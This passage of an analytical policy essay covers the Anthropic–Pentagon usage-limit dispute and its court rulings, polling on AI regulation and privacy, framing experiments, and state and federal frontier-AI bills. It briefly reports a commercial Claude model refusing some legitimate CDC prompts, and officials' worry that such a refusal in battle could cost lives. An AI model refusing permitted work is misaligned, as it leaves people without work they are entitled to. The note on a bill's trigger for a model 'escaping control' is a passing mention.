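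One official also said the policy amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement does its job. Gizmodo agreed but thought the policy was as much a legal matter, because agencies have surveilled people without warrants before.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had its own version of the policy. That version allowed Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and assist with offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can attack without a human decision. Under those limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top secret clearance.

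In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records most of what followed:

- **January 9, 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract.
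- **Mid-February:** The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept such terms and considering cutting Anthropic off, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).
- **February 24:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.
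- **February 26:** Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.
- **February 27:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.
- **March 3:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, relying on two separate laws.
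- **March 9:** Anthropic sued in two courts.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though he was criticizing a rival that had just replaced his company. If OpenAI's safeguards did block the two uses Anthropic had refused, the Pentagon was objecting mainly to Anthropic's control over the limits. If they did not, OpenAI had accepted those uses. Either way, the Pentagon had another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal alone could not keep AI from the military.

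Negotiations continued after the designation. On March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, wrote the memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4 he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two rulings

The laws Hegseth used send challenges to different courts, and those courts reached opposite results.

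| | California, August 27 | Washington, D.C., September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decided** | Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court | A federal appeals panel, by 2 votes to 1 |
| **Law** | A military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Is a bad motive needed?** | Yes | No, according to the majority |
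| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Result** | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording partly explains the split. The appeals majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It held that the definition under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

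But both courts also ruled on whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and they drew different conclusions from the same events. Lin pointed to Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. She also found it odd that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. By April, news reports indicated that the NSA was using Mythos.

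The majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that reading, because he offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. But Michael's memo suggests that public criticism played some part. The refusal and the criticism probably both contributed.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as targeting deceptive sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

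The two rulings leave Anthropic with partial relief. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Lin had also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company. But the designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic says its designation by the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in business.

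On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

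### The case against a company veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". One can accept the argument behind that charge without disliking Anthropic. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. If suppliers attach their own moral conditions to lawful work, the rules for the armed forces will depend on which products they buy. A supplier with conservative owners might likewise refuse to let a Democratic president use its model to enforce gun laws.

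Albergotti compared Claude with ordinary software, pointing out that an agency that has bought Microsoft Office can use Excel to list weapons as freely as office supplies. The comparison explains why officials found Anthropic's terms strange, although a spreadsheet cannot read a million messages and pick out the suspicious ones.

Michael gave a more specific reason for alarm. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its two limits. A commander under attack could not wait for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei said the company had never tried to limit the military's use of Claude "in an ad hoc manner".

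The Pentagon's second argument was that a supplier able to change its model is a security risk. Michael pointed out that Anthropic can alter the model's weights and safeguards. He also cited an episode in which one of the company's executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude during a military operation. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

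Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see the prompts. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The appeals majority replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and will need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training.

The worry is reasonable even if Anthropic means well. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. But a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. At the appeals hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

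However, every advanced model is a black box in this sense, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. Unpredictability is therefore a better reason to test models and keep a second supplier ready than to exclude one company.

### The case for a limit on surveillance

Amodei argued that obeying the law is not enough, because AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency has lawfully obtained purchase records, public posts and travel data on a million Americans, and an analyst needs an hour to profile one person from them. Profiling everyone would take 500 analysts a full year. Ten thousand copies of a model, each spending a minute per person, could finish in under two hours.

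The cost of surveillance, which once protected most people, would have almost disappeared without any change in the law. American law offers limited protection against such surveillance because the Fourth Amendment often does not cover information that people have voluntarily given to a company. A contract for "all lawful uses" could therefore permit surveillance that Congress never considered.

Anthropic also objected on technical grounds, telling the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It objected to autonomous weapons for a similar reason, since it did not think Claude was reliable enough for a task where a mistake could kill someone.

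The government's best reply to Amodei is that Congress should fix outdated surveillance law. A limit in one company's contract binds only that company's customers and can disappear at the next negotiation. But Congress has been slow to pass privacy laws, and a supplier has no general duty to sell while it waits for them. Executive branch lawyers are also usually the first to decide what is lawful. When they decide in secret, as they did with the NSA's telephone programs, the public cannot object until someone reveals the decision.

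Anthropic's limit was weaker than either side's language suggested. Lin found that it was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. This undercuts Hegseth's talk of a veto, since Anthropic could not have blocked any query. The limit also protected privacy only modestly, because Americans would have had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its promise and to interpret "mass surveillance" as Anthropic did.

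### May the government punish a refusal?

Much of the public argument was about whether Anthropic could control the Pentagon's contracting, a power the company did not claim. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) begins by accepting that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, took the government's side but agreed that a company may decline government business. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects to a supplier of vital technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

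Both sides therefore accept that Anthropic may refuse and that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, but they disagree about whether the government may then label the company a security risk and exclude it from other contractors' work. Some coverage missed this disagreement. Eastman (2026) wrote in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, but Anthropic had never disputed this point.

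The government has a reason to do more than cancel its own contract. Other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the model would remain in the Pentagon's systems after that. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

That reason might justify keeping Claude out of sensitive military systems, but it cannot justify Hegseth's February order, which told Pentagon suppliers to stop using Claude even in unrelated work. It also does not explain why an ordinary contract rule against Claude in certain systems would have been inadequate. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism". CCIA represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court,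 so it has an interest in the outcome. Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis, accepted that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability but found serious legal problems in what Trump and Hegseth had done.

### Who took which side

The Republican position came from the top of the administration. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", repeating a charge Sacks had made the previous autumn. Hegseth wrote of "Silicon Valley ideology". Neither post addressed whether AI might make lawful surveillance too powerful. A year earlier in Paris, Vance had accused hostile foreign governments of using AI to surveil their users.

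Anthropic's supporters in court did not come from one party or movement. By April they included:

- **Civil-liberties groups:** the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and EFF
- **Groups that usually favor smaller government:** the Cato Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation
- **People with military or government experience:** former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI
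- **Competitors' staff:** employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities

When Anthropic filed its main brief on April 22, no outside group had yet appeared in support of the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters in court included a teachers' union but no sitting member of Congress. The court record is therefore good evidence that opposition to the designation crossed political lines, but it gives little indication of what elected Democrats or most congressional Republicans thought.

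The judges divided partly along the lines of who had appointed them. President Biden appointed Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, who ruled against it. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, who dissented. Disagreement over how far courts should defer to the military may matter as much as party. When the appeals panel refused in April to pause the designation, Henderson joined the order, which weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases "during an active military conflict", as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported.

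### Watching its own users

Anthropic refuses to help the government watch Americans, yet it scans its own customers' conversations. A critic can make a serious case that this is inconsistent. The police often need a warrant, which a judge can refuse, whereas Anthropic sets its own rules for opening a flagged conversation. Subscribers consent only by accepting terms that few of them read. Government investigators can also use a warrant to demand the conversations Anthropic stores.

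The military gets more privacy from Anthropic than a subscriber does. The government version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts, so it cannot check how the customer with the greatest power to harm people uses Claude.

Anthropic's best defense is that its monitoring differs from government surveillance in reach and consequences. The company examines what people type into its own product to find misuse, and can usually do no worse than close an account. People who dislike this can use another chatbot. A government can combine records from every part of a person's life and use them to make an arrest, and people cannot opt out. Keeping the Pentagon's prompts secret is also reasonable, because a private company should not be reading classified work.

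This defense works for monitoring that Anthropic discloses and limits to its own service. A person can reasonably let a bank check transactions for fraud and still object to the police receiving everyone's bank statements. The defense is weaker when the company reports users to the police or keeps their conversations for long periods, because its monitoring then contributes to government surveillance.

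It fails for the hidden marker in Claude Code, which used programmers' time zones to help identify users in China. Anthropic's own policy prohibited customers from tracking a person's location without consent, but Anthropic had not told these users about the check or obtained their consent.

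## What voters think, and whether framing moves them

Pollsters mostly ask whether the government should regulate AI, rather than about the particular safeguards that officials, judges and customers have argued over. Majorities in both parties support regulation. Very few polls cover storing or reading people's conversations, so it is harder to know what voters think of usage monitoring.

### A federal AI agency

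In July 2026, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation published *Common Ground 2026*, one of the largest surveys on the subject. The researchers asked about a new federal agency that would "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems", define best practices and enforce regulation. In a national sample of 2,509 adults, 79% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats favored the agency. The researchers also interviewed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts, and at least 66% of each party supported the agency in every state and district.

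The Program for Public Consultation does not campaign for policies, but it did not choose its questions neutrally. Its October summary, *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), explains that the researchers picked proposals that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys. The results therefore confirm that agreement exists on these proposals but cannot show how common agreement is across AI policy as a whole. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join.

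The Program for Public Consultation's earlier survey, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested whether people still support a rule after reading arguments against it. The rule would require AI programs to pass a test before anyone uses them for decisions on loans, hiring or medical coverage. The 1,202 adults surveyed read five arguments for the rule and five against. One objection was that testing would give "Federal bureaucrats excessive power" and let them insert their own liberal or conservative bias. The questionnaire's source for this objection was an advocacy group's claim that the Biden administration was plotting to make AI "woke".

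This objection is close to the censorship charge that House Republicans made, and 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats found it convincing. Yet 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats went on to favor the rule. Many people evidently accept that a safeguard gives officials too much power and want it anyway. But the rule covers software that makes decisions about people, not frontier models, and the tests would include checks on data privacy, so respondents did not have to choose between privacy and safety.

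### Testing, delay and privacy

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, just after Anthropic released Fable 5 and just before the government restricted it. The Miami Herald reported that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release. According to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred them to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.

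The wording probably raised the figure, because the questionnaire (AIPI, 2026) introduces government testing by mentioning cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. A question that opened with trade secrets or federal overreach might have produced a lower figure.

A week later, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether the government should be able to block an AI system found to pose a risk. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% said yes, days after the government had in effect blocked Fable 5. But the question was about a system whose risk had already been established, and Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether that was true of Fable 5.

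Support for AI safety rules remains high when pollsters mention that the rules could slow development. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological lead. It found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep safety and data-security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". The survey did not specify the rules. Asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The low figure for companies suggests weak support for self-regulation, which is how usage monitoring mostly works today.

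The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a larger party gap. It surveyed 1,320 adults, recruited at random, between June 16 and July 19, 2026, and asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 80% answered "too little", compared with 58% of Republicans. The sampling error on a difference between groups of this size is about 7 points, so the 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

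Annenberg had asked the same question in February and March, before the dispute over Fable 5. The share answering "too much" was 8% in both surveys, so the first federal restriction on a frontier model did not noticeably turn the public against regulation. Many people may not have heard of the restriction.

Opinions on regulation may also be less firmly held than these figures suggest. In early June, The Center Square, a news service, published a poll of 2,585 registered voters in which 45% said there was "too little" regulation, compared with 68% of adults in Annenberg's survey. The shares answering "about the right amount" were almost identical, at 23% and 22%. The main difference was in the share who gave none of the three answers, about 19% in The Center Square's poll and 1% in Annenberg's. Many people probably have no firm view and say "too little" when pressed.

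In 2026, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas over the next ten years. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on "personal privacy and data security", the worst result of any area, worse than jobs or children's safety. Democrats (74%) were somewhat more pessimistic than Republicans (65%). The question covers everything AI might do to privacy, from fraud to government surveillance, so it does not isolate views on safety checks by AI companies.

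| Answer | Source and date | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Create a federal AI agency** | Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | 79% | 85% | +6 |
| **Formally review advanced models before release** | AIPI, June 2026 | 64% | 76% | +12 |
| **Keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly** | Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 79% | 88% | +9 |
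| **Government has done too little to regulate AI** | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 58% | 80% | +22 |
| **AI will harm privacy and data security** | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 65% | 74% | +9 |

Democrats do not always favor AI regulation more than Republicans do. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported in March that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI. The partisan gap is largest when the question asks people to judge what the government has done so far, which prompts them to judge the president too.

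### Trust changes with the president

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. The parties differed much more over whom they trusted. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, under President Biden, with answers from February 2026, under President Trump:

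| Little or no confidence in... | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the government to regulate AI effectively** | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| **companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Distrust of the government shifted from one party to the other when the presidency changed hands, much as approval of NSA surveillance had between Bush and Obama. Distrust of companies also split along party lines, but 59% of the public distrusted them in both years because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. One likely reason for the split is that AI executives and investors had become visible allies of a Republican president.

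In a May 2026 poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

Democrats may therefore want more regulation while doubting that this administration can provide it. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks the government is incompetent may also think it has done too little. But they do not show how Democrats would judge a strict safety order from Trump, or how Republicans would judge one from a Democratic president.

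### How an experiment isolates a description

An ordinary poll cannot show whether a description changed anyone's mind. If people who call stored prompts "surveillance" also oppose storing them, the word may have turned them against the practice, or they may have chosen the word because they already disliked the practice.

A survey experiment can separate voters' existing views from the effect of framing by randomly assigning descriptions. For example, researchers could tell 2,000 people that an AI company will keep its customers' conversations for 30 days. A random half would read that the company wants to catch hackers, and the other half would read that stored conversations can leak. Because the assignment is random, both halves should contain about the same mix of Republicans, programmers and people who worry about privacy. If 60% of those who read about hackers support the rule and 48%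 of those who read about leaks do, the choice of description changed support by 12 percentage points, give or take about 4.

Privacy and safety are *issue frames* because they stress different features of the rule. A *party cue* tells people who supports the rule, for instance by naming Trump to some and a leading Democrat to others. Researchers could vary both the frame and the cue across four groups to see which matters more. If Republicans' support rose when they saw Trump's name but hardly changed between the privacy and safety frames, the cue would be affecting their views more than the argument.

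No published experiment appears to have compared describing usage monitoring as a privacy issue with describing it as a safety measure. The closest studies concern AI and jobs, AI and the environment, and other political issues.

### What the experiments found

The largest of these studies, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested messages about jobs. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans, shortly before the 2024 presidential election. Some read a statement by a fictional politician that presented AI and automation as good for the economy, bad for it, or both, while a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene.

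In the control group, 64% said yes. Compared with that group:

- The pessimistic statement raised support by 6.7 percentage points. An effect this large would appear by chance less than once in 1,000 tries if the statement really did nothing.
- The balanced statement raised support by 4.0 points.
- The optimistic statement lowered support by 2.6 points, a result that chance alone would produce about 3 times in 100.

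These effects were modest and did not differ significantly by political ideology. The statements tended to weaken opinions people already held. The pessimistic statement, for example, mostly raised fears about jobs among people who had started out optimistic. A message without a party label can therefore change opinions without widening the gap between left and right.

The effects were gone about two months later, when the researchers interviewed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups. Trump had won the election in the meantime, which may have drawn attention away from a short text about AI. A single reading seems to matter very little, though a voter who hears "surveillance" every week from a trusted politician might react more strongly.

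In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) also tested framing, in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. People who read positive messages about AI's environmental effects became more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. This suggests that an argument about one effect of AI can change views on regulating it, but neither study asked people to weigh two harms against each other. Someone deciding about stored prompts has to compare the danger from hackers with the danger from leaks.

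Most evidence on party cues comes from issues other than AI. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) told participants where the parties stood on an issue and varied how far apart the parties appeared. According to the summary in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), people moved toward their own party's position only when the parties looked polarized. When the parties looked closer together, the quality of the arguments mattered more.

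Applied to AI, this finding suggests that arguments about "privacy" and "safety" may still persuade voters on their merits, because voters do not yet see two fixed party positions. Once they do, a party's name may influence them more than any description of the policy. The same 2026 paper summarizes another study, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, in which politicized scientific information reduced support for the technologies. Warning people about the politicization, or correcting it, restored some of that support. Support for AI safeguards could change in a similar way, but nobody has shown that it does.

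*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes a more direct test, which randomly varies both the message about AI and who delivers it. The messages concern racial bias, jobs and the social effects of language models. The abstract gives no results.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants in seven countries, including the United States, compared regulatory plans whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature adds to a plan's appeal. They generally preferred safety to innovation. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted how strongly people supported regulation, though people who saw AI as very risky supported it more. Because the study combined seven countries, it could miss a party gap that exists only in the United States.

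Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues looked only at Americans in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In 2025 they found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, but party no longer significantly predicted support once they accounted for other differences between respondents. Some of the gap may therefore come from those differences rather than from party membership itself.

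### Why leaders divide when voters agree

In the Maryland researchers' battleground surveys, majorities of both parties blamed polarization on elected officials rather than on the American people. Three explanations for the gap between voters and Washington on AI are that few people base their vote on the issue, that industry influences politicians, and that polls leave out what safeguards cost.

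**Few voters consider AI a top priority.** Navigator Research's *The Overreach Backfires* (2026) reported a May 2026 poll that asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive areas to choose their top two priorities for Congress. Only 2% chose AI, compared with 28% for government corruption. Navigator advises Democrats on messaging but had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant. In December 2025, its *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI, 25% trusted Republicans more, and most trusted neither or did not know.

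A politician can ignore an 80% majority at little risk if almost none of those people will base their vote on the issue. Battiston and colleagues add that raising the issue may not win votes either. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on AI, and the pessimistic statement made no significant difference.

Low salience explains why leaders are free to disagree with voters, but not why they take opposite sides. Low salience may also be temporary. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, while views on regulation changed far less. People evidently form stronger opinions when AI threatens to raise their electricity bills or change their neighborhood, but a 30-day storage rule has no such visible effect on most voters.

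At least one party's strategists have already tested how to use AI as an issue against the other party. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticized an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, because the survey's last slide identified rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". ITIF, a technology think tank that has argued against precautionary AI rules, has a stake in discrediting the survey, but the slide is evidence of this testing regardless of ITIF's motives.

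**Industry has more influence on leaders than on voters.** Republican voters and Republican leaders seem to disagree about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that these voters prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them pay for harm. They also agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the institute is a conservative group that campaigns for AI regulation, and people often overstate how much a single issue would affect their vote.

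In a January brief, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) described Representative Jay Obernolte, who was discussing a federal framework with the White House, as "known to work closely with the industry." Close contact is consistent with influence but does not prove that money changed a politician's position. Donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, and a Republican may sincerely believe, as David Sacks does, that delay would help China. Better evidence would come from comparing legislators from similar districts who did and did not receive industry money, or from showing that positions changed after donations arrived.

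Research on state legislatures describes industry as one part of a longer process of polarization. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad agreement at first, when neither party had claimed AI as its issue and legislators deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated, AI became linked to subjects the parties already disagreed on, and bills moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, but the case studies support the same findings.

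On this view, leaders divide partly because they have to choose specific rules. Most voters can agree that AI needs regulation without saying whether Congress or the states should write the rules, or whether an agency may delay a release. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure.

Many polls name the cost that industry mentions most, so the explanation that polls leave out costs is only partly right. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) found that 62% of voters wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation", while 20% wanted fewer rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters would accept stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats,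 but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

Balara (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful AI development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. A conservative news outlet, a polling firm and Gallup all found majorities for caution, so a single sponsor's wording cannot explain the result.

None of these polls mentions that safety measures could reduce privacy. Gallup combined "AI safety and data security" in one phrase, so a respondent who cared only about privacy could give the same answer as one who cared only about bioweapons. The Maryland researchers likewise included privacy protection in the proposed safety tests. These surveys therefore don't show what people who endorsed both goals would accept when the two conflict, as they did when Anthropic began storing business customers' prompts. More Americans expect AI to harm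 privacy than anything else Annenberg asked about, so support for "AI safety rules" may well overstate support for letting a company keep and search people's conversations.

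## How the two descriptions enter bills, agencies and campaigns

Pollsters seldom ask voters to weigh privacy against safety, and legislators working on frontier AI have mostly avoided the question too. They have argued instead about catastrophes and about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains nothing on whether a developer may store or read its customers' conversations.

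### State laws and preemption

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, regulate the developers of frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with a later Illinois law and lists their subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three subjects concern what a developer discloses about its own conduct. The laws help the public check a company's safety claims but do little for a customer worried about stored prompts.

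*Preemption* means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Mondaq's *Trump Signs EO on AI Cybersecurity and Senate Floats New Approach* reports that he tied the moratorium to broadband funding because the Senate's Byrd Rule requires provisions in such a bill to concern federal money. Senator Ed Markey objected that the moratorium would remove state rules "with no federal alternative" and give technology giants "a blank check".

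The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in July 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The result is poor evidence that senators oppose preemption in general. Cruz had offered nothing to replace the state laws, and within a year members of both parties were proposing to override some of those laws in exchange for federal rules.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to curb states' power to regulate AI. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and states kept legislating. The following spring, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, on transparency and accountability for the largest models.

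LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California bills in September 2026. SB 813 has a state agency designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither includes the "kill switch" requirement of the vetoed SB 1047.

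In the preemption fight, supporters of a national rule call state laws a "patchwork" that slows American companies, while opponents call the same laws the only protection people have until Congress acts. Privacy hardly features in either description. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states also disagree about definitions and scope, details that have often blocked legislation before. Those differences give the word "patchwork" some basis, though three large states require similar disclosures.

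### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-led the 2024 task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They argued in a joint Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, their draft combined federal safety rules with an override of state laws on model development that would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

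The draft's override of state laws drew most of the criticism. Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety in *Congress Should Do Something*, but "net-negative as written" because it displaced so much state law. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, strongly opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

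Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and reports five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets duties that grow with the size of the company:

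- **Frontier developers**, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
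- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a federally licensed assessor, which would report on them at least every six months.

The bill's lead sponsor was a Republican, but it used the computing threshold from Biden's 2023 order, which the Republican platform had called dangerous. It also required considerably more of developers than Biden had.

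The bill also creates a power to stop a model. It applies when a model presents an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The procedure would run as follows:

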